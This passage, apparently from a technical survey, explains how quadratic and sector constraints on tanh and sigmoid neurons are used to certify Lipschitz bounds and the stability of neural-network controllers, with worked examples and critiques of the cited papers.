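Since Δw₁ − Δw₂ = e₁ − e₂, the Lipschitz constant is at most 2h, or 0.606. The network's slope at x = 0.5 has magnitude exactly 2h, so the bound cannot be improved.

Both ends of the slope range affect the bound in this example. Setting the lower slope to 0 would raise it by about 30%, to 0.786. The original ECLipsE algorithms require a lower slope of 0. Xu and Sivaranjani remove that restriction and allow a different range for every neuron. Their algorithm goes through the layers in order, computing each layer's intervals and slope ranges and then solving a small SDP, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. A faster variant replaces the SDPs with formulas, but sets positive lower slopes back to 0.

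They also prove that narrowing any neuron's slope range never makes the optimal SDP bound worse. The inequality for a wide range follows from the one for a narrower range inside it, so by the S-lemma it equals a nonnegative multiple of the narrow inequality plus a nonnegative remainder. Any bound proved with the wide range can therefore be proved with the narrow one.

Xu and Sivaranjani's general rule correctly takes the smallest and largest derivatives on the interval as the slope bounds. Their printed formula for tanh is wrong when the interval contains 0, because it always takes the upper slope from the endpoint nearer to 0. On [−1, 2] it gives 0.420, although the derivative at 0 is 1, so a program that used it would produce unsound bounds. Their sigmoid formula uses an upper slope of 0.25 on every interval, which is sound but on [4, 8] is 14 times the largest derivative.

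In experiments, Xu and Sivaranjani report much tighter bounds than global methods give. As the input region shrinks, their bounds approach the norm of the network's exact derivative at the region's centre. The slope formulas predict this, since each neuron's smallest and largest slopes converge to the same number.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer found almost no benefit on a larger region. They trained 100 recurrent tanh networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, with inputs scaled to [−1, 1], and bounded the sensitivity of predictions after 1 to 100 time steps. Interval bound propagation supplied the local slope ranges, starting from the full range [−1, 1] for every input and hidden value. Local ranges lowered the certified bounds by only 1.1% on average:

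| Sequence length | Average reduction from local slope ranges |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.8% |
| 10 to 50 | 1.2% |
| 50 to 100 | 1.3% |

With global slopes, the certified bound for a single time step was less than 1% above the highest sensitivity found by search. For long sequences it was about 30% above, which left room for a larger improvement.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer suggest that the most sensitive inputs were already inside [−1, 1], since tanh is steepest near the origin, and conclude that the gain was too small to justify a bound that holds only for scaled inputs. Their starting intervals probably also limited the gain. Every input and hidden value can range over [−1, 1], so a neuron's interval contains 0 unless its bias is larger in magnitude than the sum of its absolute weights. When the interval contains 0, the upper slope is 1, the same as in the global range. Local slope ranges help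 most when the input region is small or when the biases keep the neurons' intervals away from 0, as in the two-neuron example.

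## When a proof must rule saturation out: controllers for unstable systems

Saturation kept the state bounded in the system x⁺ = 0.5x + 2tanh(x) because the tanh term pushed it outwards. A controller for an unstable system instead has to push the state back, because the state grows on its own. Once the neurons saturate, the network can't push any harder, so the state can grow without bound.

The simplest example is

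x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x).

Without the tanh term, x grows by 20% per step. Near the origin, tanh(x) is close to x, so the next state is about 0.2x. Far from the origin, the controller can subtract at most 1, which can't offset the growth once 20% of x exceeds 1. From x = 6, the next states are about 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73.

The two effects balance where 0.2x = tanh(x), at x ≈ ±4.9995. Since 1.2x − tanh(x) increases with x, a state between 0 and 4.9995 stays positive and shrinks to 0, while a state above 4.9995 grows forever. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at its equilibrium, is therefore |x| < 4.9995. No controller with outputs limited to ±1 can extend this region beyond |x| = 5, because 1.2x − 1 ≥ x for every x ≥ 5.

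The global sector [0, 1] allows tanh(x) to be replaced by kx for any gain k between 0 and 1, which gives x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x. With k = 0 the state grows by 20% per step, so this sector alone cannot prove stability. Better global constraints cannot prove global stability either, because they must hold for tanh itself, and the system with tanh is not globally stable.

The state shrinks whenever k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. For x in [−b, b], the local sector is [tanh(b)/b, 1], so the proof works as long as tanh(b)/b is above 0.2:

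| b | Smallest gain on [−b, b] | Largest possible \|x⁺\|/\|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.718 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.868 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.950 |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 1.033 |

With w = tanh(x), one identity covers every b below 4.9995:

x² − (1.2x − w)² = 2.5(w − 0.2x)(x − w) + 1.5(w − 0.2x)².

The first term on the right is the sector inequality for [0.2, 1] with multiplier 2.5. If 0 < |x| < 4.9995, then w lies strictly between 0.2x and x, so both terms are positive and |x⁺| < |x|. In this example, the local sector proves stability on the entire region of attraction.

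Written with a sigmoid, the same controller is 2σ(2x) − 1, and the lower sector slope has to be above 0.05.

### A Lyapunov function with local sectors

Yin and colleagues extend this argument to a linear plant controlled by a network with any number of neurons. The plant is the system under control, with

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),

where u is the network's output. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity that decreases at every step until the system reaches its equilibrium. In the scalar example it was x². For a state with several coordinates they use V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and the goal is to show that every trajectory that starts in it converges to the equilibrium.

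The user first chooses a limit δ for the pre-activations in the first layer. Interval bound propagation turns it into limits for the later layers, and these give each neuron a local sector [αᵢ, βᵢ]. An SDP then looks for P and nonnegative multipliers λᵢ that satisfy two conditions:

1. For every x and w that are not both zero, V(Ax + Bu) − V(x) + Σλᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0.
2. For every row Wᵢ of the first weight matrix, WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ².

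The first condition is a matrix inequality that is linear in P and λ, because u and v are linear in x and w. When it is satisfied, V decreases at any state where the sector inequalities hold.

The second condition keeps the state where the sectors hold. The largest value of Wᵢx on the ellipsoid is √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), so the condition says that every state in the ellipsoid gives first-layer pre-activations between −δ and δ. Although P appears as an inverse, an equivalent matrix inequality is linear in P:

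[δ² Wᵢ; Wᵢᵀ P] ⪰ 0.

If the network has nonzero biases, its neurons usually have nonzero equilibrium values, so each sector has to be centred at its neuron's equilibrium point (v*, w*).

In the scalar example, P is a single number p, and the second condition becomes p ≥ 1/b². For b = 4, the values p = 1/16 and λ = 0.15 satisfy both conditions, which proves that every state with |x| ≤ 4 converges to 0.

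The first condition alone doesn't limit the size of the region, because multiplying P and λ by the same positive number doesn't change whether it holds. It also holds for p = 1/100 and λ = 0.024, which gives the interval |x| ≤ 10. This interval contains the diverging state x = 6. The second condition fails for this choice, since 1/100 is less than 1/16.

### Why the argument is not circular

The sectors hold only if the state stays in the ellipsoid, and the proof that it stays there uses the sectors. This looks circular, but the argument goes forward one step at a time:

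1. The starting state is in the ellipsoid by assumption.
2. By the second condition, the first-layer pre-activations at this step lie between −δ and δ. Interval propagation then puts all later pre-activations within their limits, so every sector inequality holds at this step.
3. The first condition now shows that V decreases, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next state, and so on for every later step.

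The proof uses the sectors at one step only to draw a conclusion about the next step. It would be circular to derive stability by assuming that all future pre-activations stay within their limits. The second condition makes that assumption unnecessary because it compares two fixed sets, the ellipsoid and the states allowed by the limits, and doesn't depend on the plant's motion.

The set of all states where the sectors hold can't replace the ellipsoid. V decreases in that set, but a trajectory can still leave it before converging. When the state has several coordinates, one can grow for a while even though V is falling.

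### Choosing the interval

Increasing δ leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, which makes the first condition harder to satisfy. If δ is too large, no P satisfies it. Yin and colleagues suggest using the same δ for every first-layer neuron, solving the SDP for a range of δ values and keeping the largest ellipsoid. For each value, the solver minimises the trace of P, which tends to make the ellipsoid larger.

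The scalar example has no such compromise, since the proved region grows with b until the proof fails at b = 4.9995. With more coordinates, the best δ can be well below the largest δ for which the proof works, because looser sectors also restrict the shape of the ellipsoid.

### The pendulum

Yin and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The pendulum was 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg, and the motor's torque was limited to 0.7 Nm. Gravity exerted a torque of up to 0.736 Nm, so the motor could not hold the pendulum still between about 72° and 108° from upright. The controller was a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases, trained by reinforcement learning.

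This plant is not linear, because the pull of gravity depends on the sine of the angle θ and the motor clips large commands. A second theorem in the paper handles such plants by adding constraints for the parts that are not linear. Both parts get local sectors:

- For angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42°), the difference θ − sin θ lies in the sector [0, 0.087].
- If the network's command never exceeds ū, where ū is above 0.7 Nm, the clipped command lies in the sector [0.7/ū, 1].

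The lower slope for the motor has the same form as tanh(b)/b, the largest output divided by the largest input. Like a saturated neuron, a motor that saturates too deeply has too little gain to hold the pendulum.

The proof assumes that first-layer pre-activations stay within ±0.1, where tanh is almost linear. Solving the SDP gives an ellipsoid in which this assumption and the one about the angle both hold. The proof guarantees that the pendulum returns to upright from any state in this ellipsoid, but it doesn't cover the network's behaviour when the first layer is saturated.

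### A car, and a constraint that links time steps

The second example is a car that has to follow a straight lane at 28 m/s. Its state consists of the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. A car with a constant heading error and no steering correction leaves its lane, so a proof again has to exclude a controller gain of 0. The network had the same architecture, and the steering angle was limited to 30°. The proof also allowed for an unknown error in the steering, with a gain of at most 0.1.

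The sector constraints let a neuron's gain change freely from one time step to the next. A real neuron uses the same curve at every step, so its slope restriction limits how its output can change. To include this, Yin and colleagues add what control engineers call an off-by-one constraint. For the slope range [0, 1] it is

Σ w(t)·[(v(t) − w(t)) − (v(t−1) − w(t−1))] ≥ 0,

where t runs from 0 to any final step N, and v and w are zero before the first step.

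For tanh the inequality has a short proof. Let g = v − w. Since g increases with v, the output w is an increasing function of g. Let H(g) be the area under its graph between 0 and g. H is convex and never negative, and its slope is w, so

w(t)·[g(t) − g(t−1)] ≥ H(g(t)) − H(g(t−1)).

When we add these inequalities over time, everything on the right cancels except H(g(N)), which is at least 0.

A term of the sum can be negative. If v goes from 0 to 2 and then to 1, the two terms are 0.999 and −0.607, and their sum is 0.391. The stability proof therefore adds up the changes in V from the start to step N, instead of treating each step separately. It can still show that the state stays in the ellipsoid at every step, because the sum is nonnegative for every N.

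The SDP becomes larger because the Lyapunov function must also depend on v(t−1) − w(t−1) for each neuron. For this network, that adds 64 coordinates to the car's four.

The next table compares the results with and without the extra constraint. The first two rows use δ = 0.6.

| | Local sectors only | With the off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P for the car's state | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
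| Largest δ for which the SDP succeeds | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Lower sector slope at that δ | 0.873 | 0.632 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself, as the paper states. The volume therefore grew by a factor of about 1.85, not 3.4, and the ellipsoid became about 17% longer on average across its four dimensions.

The extra constraint lets the proof tolerate much more saturation. It raises the largest δ from 0.67, where tanh has lost an eighth of its gain, to 1.4, where it has lost more than a third. The experiment covers only one trained network, so it does not show how large the benefit is in general.

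### Making a controller easier to prove stable

Training can keep the neurons away from saturation. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) rescales each weight matrix during training so that its norm equals a chosen number. Smaller norms in the hidden layers give smaller pre-activations for the same state, and therefore narrower local sectors.

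They first tried this with the small-gain theorem, an older stability test. A system's gain is the largest ratio of its output energy to its input energy, and the theorem guarantees stability if the plant's gain times the controller's gain is less than 1. A controller that does nothing has a gain of 0 and would pass for any plant with a finite gain. An unstable plant has no finite gain, so the test doesn't apply to the pendulum. For a stable aircraft model with a gain of 30.8, they limited each of the three weight matrices to a norm of 0.31. Multiplying the three norms by the aircraft's gain gives 0.92, so the controller passed the test, but it performed poorly.

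Their second method limits only the hidden layers and leaves the output layer free. After training, they apply the theorem with the ellipsoid. These are the matrix norms for the pendulum controllers, each with two layers of 64 tanh neurons:

| Limit on hidden layers | First layer | Second layer | Output layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | 4.20 | 1.17 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.84 | 1.7 |
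| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 2.5 |

With a limit of 0.5, training made the output weights much larger, which let the network produce strong commands from small activations. The output layer is linear, so it doesn't saturate.

For a state with norm 1, the norms in the row for 0.5 bound the pre-activations by 0.5 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, so the lower sector slopes are 0.924 and 0.980. Without a limit, the bounds are 3.4 and 14.4, and the slopes are 0.29 and 0.07.

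Takase and colleagues found larger proved regions with the limits than without them, and the smallest limit gave the largest region. The controllers trained with limits performed about as well as the one trained without them, although the smaller limits slowed learning. The comparison of regions comes from one training run per setting, but the sector slopes explain why the limits gave larger regions.

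### Training with the stability condition

Another approach includes the stability condition in training. The weights are then unknown too, and their products with P and λ make the problem nonconvex.

In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin and colleagues get around this with a change of variables. For a neuron in the sector [α, β], they write

w = ((α + β)/2)v + ((β − α)/2)z,

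where z lies in the sector [−1, 1]. They then use P⁻¹, the inverses of the multipliers and products of these with the transformed weights as the unknowns. The stability condition is convex in these new unknowns, though their relation to the original weights is not.

The training objective rewards close imitation of an expert controller and a large ellipsoid. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the network and an SDP that finds a nearby set of transformed weights satisfying the stability condition. A penalty reduces the difference between the two sets of weights. The ellipsoid must also stay inside a box of permitted states, which supplies the intervals for the local sectors.

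The guarantee applies to the trained network only if the two sets of weights agree. In the reported runs, the algorithm stopped after 16 to 20 iterations, when the norm of the difference was still 0.17 for a pendulum controller and 0.14 and 0.08 for two car controllers. It would be safer to hold the trained weights fixed afterwards and check them with the original theorem, which means solving a convex problem.

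The car experiments also showed a trade-off between accuracy and stability. Giving the ellipsoid five times as much weight in the objective raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 543 to 663, which increased the ellipsoid's volume by about 10%, but the network imitated the expert less closely. Yin and colleagues set all biases to zero to keep the equilibrium at the origin, a choice they call "arguably an underuse" of neural networks.

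In *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) train controllers with internal memory. They alternate gradient steps with projections that move the parameters to a nearby point satisfying a stability condition, which a change of variables has made convex. For a linear plant, the convex condition is equivalent to the original nonconvex one, so it excludes no controller that satisfies the original.

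They use global sectors, so the proof covers all starting states. For tanh, the global sector includes a gain of 0, so the loop must remain stable even if every neuron outputs zero. This is possible for an unstable plant because the controller also has linear terms that bypass the neurons. In the scalar example, replacing the controller by −0.5x − 0.5tanh(x) gives x⁺ = (0.7 − 0.5k)x, which shrinks for every tanh gain k between 0 and 1. But the linear term −0.5x is unbounded, so if the real actuator can saturate, the region of attraction is limited again.

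### Other ways to find a region of attraction

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues study positive systems, whose states can never become negative. A much simpler test works for these plants. If the controller's output lies between two lines, it's enough to check a condition on the plant at each of the two slopes. Aizerman's conjecture that checking only straight lines is enough is false in general, but a version of it holds for positive systems.

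One example is an unstable plant with two coordinates, controlled by a network whose input is y = x₁ + x₂. The network's slope must be between −3 and −1.276, and the bounds described earlier guarantee this for y up to 12.2.

A trajectory that starts with y ≤ 12.2 could still leave that range before converging. The proof therefore bounds y using a linear Lyapunov function c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ with positive weights whose ratio is 0.42. Since this function cannot increase, y never exceeds its starting value divided by 0.42. Trajectories that start with y ≤ 5.12 therefore stay below 12.2 and converge.

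A shorter interval might give a better result, and choosing its length involves the same compromise as choosing δ. If the bound on the network's slope were −1.5 instead of −1.276, the ratio of the weights could be as high as 0.57, and less of the interval would be lost.

They also computed a quadratic Lyapunov function and enlarged its ellipse for as long as the function decreased at sampled points on the boundary. The resulting region was the largest they compared, including one from the method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak. But it contains the point x₁ = 16, x₂ = 0, where y is well above 12.2 and the sector bound no longer applies. Where the bound doesn't apply, only the sampled points support the claim that the function decreases, so the region is an unproven estimate.

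The comparison used one plant with two coordinates. The linear test took half a millisecond, the SDP 1.03 seconds, and the sampling method 5.45 seconds.

### An application to a power grid

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the training method from the imitation-learning paper to a small grid with diesel generators and wind turbines. When demand rises suddenly, the grid's frequency drops. The network computes how much extra power a turbine should supply to keep the frequency above 59.5 Hz.

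They assume that every neuron satisfies a local sector, but they give no counterpart of the second condition in Yin, Seiler and Arcak's theorem. The stability proof therefore holds only if pre-activations stay within the intervals where the sectors are valid. Using the global sector [0, 1] for tanh would remove this restriction, provided that the grid is stable when the network's gain is 0 and the SDP still succeeds.

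The evidence for the 59.5 Hz limit comes from simulations. After a sudden load of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the network and to about 59.5 Hz with it. In a simpler model of the grid, some trajectories went slightly below the limit, which Kamal and colleagues attribute to prediction errors. The controller in the full simulation also sets small network outputs to zero, which reduces its gain to 0 near the equilibrium. The stability analysis does not include this step.

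## Constraints that link several neurons

The constraints so far treat each neuron separately, so a proof based on them has to cover networks in which every neuron has its own activation function. In most networks, all neurons share one function, so their points (v, w) lie on a single curve.

The two points in a slope restriction can come from two neurons i and j of the same network at the same input. If the slopes lie between 0 and β, then

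(wᵢ − wⱼ)(β(vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0.

As before, β is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, which needs no shift because only differences appear.

### Neurons with similar inputs

For two tanh neurons with inputs v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1.1, the sector constraints and output bounds allow w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, even though the inputs are almost equal. The pair constraint rules out this combination because its left side is 1·(0.1 − 1) = −0.9.

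The next table gives the range of w₂ − w₁ for several pairs of inputs.

| v₁ and v₂ | Sectors and output bounds | With the pair constraint | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.039 |
| 3 and 3.1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| 3 and 5 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.0049 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1.523 |

The constraint is useful when the two inputs are close together. For the saturated neurons with inputs 3 and 5, it adds only that w₂ ≥ w₁. Its upper limit of 2 on the difference is weaker than the limit the output bounds already give, and the constraints still allow both neurons to be off. A sector centred at (2, 0.964) gives much tighter bounds, restricting both outputs to between 0.964 and 1.

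The network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5 benefits because its two inputs always differ by 2. Writing d = w₁ − w₂, the identity

2d = d(2 − d) + d²

proves d ≥ 0, so the output is never below −0.5. This bound is exact, since the output approaches −0.5 as x grows. If x can take any value, the sectors and output bounds alone prove nothing better than −2.5.

A narrower slope range gives a tighter constraint for saturated neurons. If interval propagation shows that both inputs lie in [3, 5], then β can be 0.0099, the largest derivative of tanh there (rounded up). Outputs whose inputs differ by 2 can then differ by at most 0.0198. When the neurons have different intervals, the slope range has to cover every chord between them. For inputs in [−5, −3] and [3, 5], each neuron's slopes are below 0.01, but the chord from −3 to 3 has a slope of 0.33. The range of derivatives over [−5, 5] is a safe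 choice.

### Using odd symmetry

Tanh is odd, so if (vⱼ, wⱼ) is on its graph, so is (−vⱼ, −wⱼ). Applying the slope restriction to this point and (vᵢ, wᵢ) gives

(wᵢ + wⱼ)(vᵢ + vⱼ − wᵢ − wⱼ) ≥ 0.

The odd-symmetry constraint is useful when the two inputs nearly cancel. With inputs 3 and −2.9, the sectors and output bounds allow w₁ + w₂ to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the first pair constraint does not narrow this range. The odd-symmetry constraint narrows it to between 0 and 0.1, and the true sum is 0.0011.

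It also removes a dependence on how the network is written. Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but if the neuron's input was nearly equal to another neuron's, the two inputs become nearly opposite. With only the first kind of pair constraint, the same function could therefore get two different bounds.

For the sigmoid, the mirror image of (vⱼ, wⱼ) is (−vⱼ, 1 − wⱼ), and the constraint becomes

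(wᵢ + wⱼ − 1)((vᵢ + vⱼ)/4 − (wᵢ + wⱼ − 1)) ≥ 0.

The constraint is false without the −1, because at vᵢ = vⱼ = 0 both outputs are 1/2 and the left side would be 1·(0 − 1) = −1.

The sectors, the pair constraints and the odd-symmetry constraints all hold for a set of points exactly when some odd curve with slopes between 0 and 1 passes through every point. Adding the origin and each point's reflection through it, then joining neighbouring points with straight lines, gives such a curve. A proof that uses these constraints therefore has to cover one unknown curve shared by all the neurons, instead of a separate unknown gain for each neuron.

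The line w = v is one such curve, so linking neurons does not tighten bounds whose worst case lies on that line. In the network tanh(tanh(x)) with x in [−1, 1], the values x = w₁ = w₂ = 1 satisfy every constraint in this family, so the upper bound on the output stays at 1.

### All the pairs in one matrix

Fazlyab and colleagues give each pair a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and add the constraints up. With v and w now standing for the vectors of all pre-activations and post-activations, the sum has the block matrix

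[−2αβT (α + β)T; (α + β)T −2T], where T = Σ λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ.

Here eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over all pairs with i < j. For three neurons, T is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | λ₁₂ + λ₁₃ | −λ₁₂ | −λ₁₃ |
| **2** | −λ₁₂ | λ₁₂ + λ₂₃ | −λ₂₃ |
| **3** | −λ₁₃ | −λ₂₃ | λ₁₃ + λ₂₃ |

Every row adds up to 0. For tanh, the sector constraints fit into the same blocks and add their own multipliers to the diagonal.

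The odd-symmetry constraints add terms μᵢⱼ(eᵢ + eⱼ)(eᵢ + eⱼ)ᵀ with μᵢⱼ ≥ 0, which put nonnegative entries off the diagonal. If λᵢⱼ and μᵢⱼ are both positive, the part they have in common is equivalent to two sector constraints, so each pair needs only one number, of either sign. The condition on T is then that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

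### Where the pair constraint is false

A Lipschitz proof compares the network at two inputs and works with the differences Δv and Δw. Applying the pair constraint to these differences is a mistake. Suppose two tanh neurons start at 0 and 3 and both inputs rise by 1. Their outputs rise by 0.762 and 0.004, so

(Δw₁ − Δw₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) = −0.574.

The two chords lie on different parts of the curve, so their slopes can differ. In the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, the inputs to both tanh functions change by the same amount, so the false constraint would require Δw₁ = Δw₂ and wrongly imply that the network is constant.

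The original version of LipSDP allowed a full matrix T for these differences. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps T diagonal because other researchers found counterexamples. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) cites a counterexample as showing that T must be diagonal in safety verification too. That conclusion is too strong, because safety verification compares two neurons at the same input, where the pair constraint follows directly from the slope restriction.

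A Lipschitz proof can link neurons by keeping the values at both inputs as separate variables. A network with n neurons then gives 2n points on the curve, and the pair constraint holds for any two of them. For ReLU, *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives the complete set of quadratic constraints for both values and differences.

### What slope information can provide at most

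Control theorists studied repeated functions well before anyone used them to verify neural networks. In *New results for analysis of systems with repeated nonlinearities*, D'Amato and colleagues (2001) gave constraints for systems in which the same increasing or slope-restricted function appears several times. Chu (2001) sharpened earlier results in *Further results for systems with repeated scalar nonlinearities* and discussed how to extend them to functions that are not odd.

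Kulkarni and Safonov (2002), in *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities*, then derived the largest possible class of multipliers for repeated increasing functions. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain what this means for functions through the origin with slopes in [0, 1]. The constraints are

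wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0,

where Q is any doubly hyperdominant matrix. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) defines such a matrix as one with no positive entries off the diagonal and no negative row or column sums. (Vahedi Noori and colleagues reverse the sign of the off-diagonal entries in their written definition, but their formula has it right.)

The matrix Q need not be symmetric, so this class contains more than sums of pair constraints. With g = v − w, one example for three neurons is

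w₁(g₁ − g₂) + w₂(g₂ − g₃) + w₃(g₃ − g₁) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds because g and w both increase with v, and a sum of products is largest when both lists are in the same order. Any three points that satisfy the pair constraints also satisfy it, but no choice of multipliers can derive it from them, so adding it makes new proofs available to the solver. The off-by-one constraint in the stability proof for the car also belongs to this class, but it links time steps of one neuron instead of separate neurons.

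Since the class is the largest possible, further improvement for tanh must come from properties that not all slope-restricted functions share, such as odd symmetry or limited range.

### The cost of linking neurons

A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons. Xue and colleagues' test network, with 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons, has 114,960 pairs but needs only 480 sector multipliers. Fazlyab and colleagues consider it infeasible to link every pair even in medium-sized networks.

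Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the pair constraints for this reason, and also because those constraints destroy sparsity. With separate constraints for each neuron, most entries of the SDP's matrix are zero, because each neuron's constraint involves only its own output and the outputs of the previous layer. Solvers can use this pattern of zeros to replace one large matrix inequality with several small ones.

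Xue and colleagues prove that this replacement loses no accuracy. For the 12-layer network, it turns a matrix with about 480 rows into blocks with at most 121 rows each. Solving time usually grows at least cubically with matrix size, so the smaller blocks save a lot of time. A software package that reformulates the problem often made the original SDP more than ten times faster to solve, but the original SDP sometimes ran out of memory on this network.

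Constraints on pairs of neurons within one layer preserve the matrix's zero pattern. For a pair in neighbouring layers, the product vᵢwⱼ links the output of the later neuron to the inputs of the earlier one, so the constraint spans three layers instead of two. A constraint on a pair from distant layers fills in entries far from the diagonal. Linking only neighbouring layers would be a compromise, since the blocks would grow but remain much smaller than the full matrix.

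### Measured benefits

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the pair constraints on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer. The constraints tightened the output bounds, especially in deep networks. Pairs within one layer made no difference, and most pairs across layers were redundant too. The useful pairs therefore linked neurons in different layers, which destroys sparsity. Fazlyab and colleagues leave open how to identify the useful pairs in advance.

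These experiments used ReLU, and the results may not carry over to tanh. Two ReLU neurons that are both always active have a chord slope of exactly 1. The pair constraint is then an equation and its multiplier can have either sign, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*. Two tanh neurons with different inputs never have a chord slope of exactly 0 or 1, so this does not apply to them. Pairs within a layer did not help in the experiments, but the pair constraint raised the lower bound of the two-neuron network above, which has only one hidden layer, from −2.5 to −0.5. Random weights rarely make two pre-activations move together as they do in that network, which may explain the difference. Newton and Papachristodoulou test tanh and sigmoid networks, but without the pair constraints.

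The clearest numerical results for tanh come from recurrent networks. Vahedi Noori and colleagues bound how strongly a disturbance can affect the output of a small system with two ReLU neurons, using constraints that link the neurons across up to six time steps. They also compute bounds using only the doubly hyperdominant constraints. These bounds still hold if tanh replaces ReLU, because their proof uses nothing specific to ReLU.

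| Time steps linked | Bound from slope constraints (ReLU or tanh) | Bound with ReLU constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The bound for tanh falls by a factor of eight, and the longest calculation took 0.61 seconds. The six-step proof checks its Lyapunov function only once every six steps, which may also account for some of the improvement.

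Their other example tests how strong the feedback around a single activation function can be before stability fails. The sector constraint alone proves stability up to a strength of about 0.65. Linking 12 time steps raises this to 0.89, and an older method that links time steps through a filter reaches 1.087. For tanh, 1.087 is the true limit, because tanh(v) is close to v for small signals and the linear loop is unstable beyond that strength. The ReLU constraints prove stability up to 181.5, so using them for a tanh neuron could wrongly certify an unstable system as stable.

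## Constraints fitted to the curve and checked by computer

The inequalities so far come from general properties, such as a slope range or a bounded output, or from calculation by hand. A computer can instead search for quadratics that follow the tanh curve closely. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche fit candidate inequalities to sample points and then prove that each candidate holds on the whole curve.

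A candidate has six coefficients:

q(v, w) = c₁v² + c₂w² + c₃vw + c₄v + c₅w + c₆ ≥ 0.

A sector is bounded by two straight lines, but the boundary of a general quadratic constraint can be any conic section, so it can bend with the curve. For example, the boundary of the tail inequality v(1 − w) ≤ 0.2785 is a hyperbola.

### Fitting the candidates

For each candidate, Khalife and colleagues choose a short piece of the curve and three groups of points:

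- points on that piece, which shape the candidate there
- points spread over the whole curve, which discourage it from cutting off other parts
- points off the curve that the candidate should exclude

They then choose the coefficients by minimising

(ρ/2)(c₁² + … + c₆²) + a weighted sum of violations,

where the program counts a violation whenever q is below a margin γ at a point on the curve or above −γ at a point off it. Without the first term, the program could meet any margin by multiplying all six coefficients by a large number. The values of q at fixed points depend linearly on the coefficients, so this is a convex quadratic program.

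The tanh fit uses the interval [−20, 20], 5,000 points along the curve and a margin of 0.01. Since tanh is odd, only the left half needs fitting. The pieces [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0] give upper limits on w, and the pieces [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5] give lower limits. Reflecting these four candidates through the origin gives four more, for a total of eight.

Every candidate needs a proof, because one that holds at every sample may still fail between samples. For example, the false sector from earlier, [0, 0.58] centred at (2, tanh 2), holds at all 81 multiples of 0.5 in [−20, 20]. The fitting program can also accept a violation at a sample if the penalty is small enough.

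### Proving a candidate on the whole curve

The proofs use sums of squares. A polynomial that equals a sum of squared polynomials can't be negative, and an SDP can search for such a sum. To prove q ≥ 0 on a set described by inequalities gⱼ ≥ 0, the solver looks for polynomials s₀, s₁, … that are sums of squares and satisfy

q = s₀ + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + ….

This is the S-procedure with polynomials as multipliers instead of constants.

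Tanh is not a polynomial, so Khalife and colleagues replace its curve with a thin strip around a polynomial p. If |tanh(v) − p(v)| ≤ ε on an interval, the curve lies in the strip |w − p(v)| ≤ ε on that interval, and any candidate constraint that holds throughout the strip also holds on the curve there.

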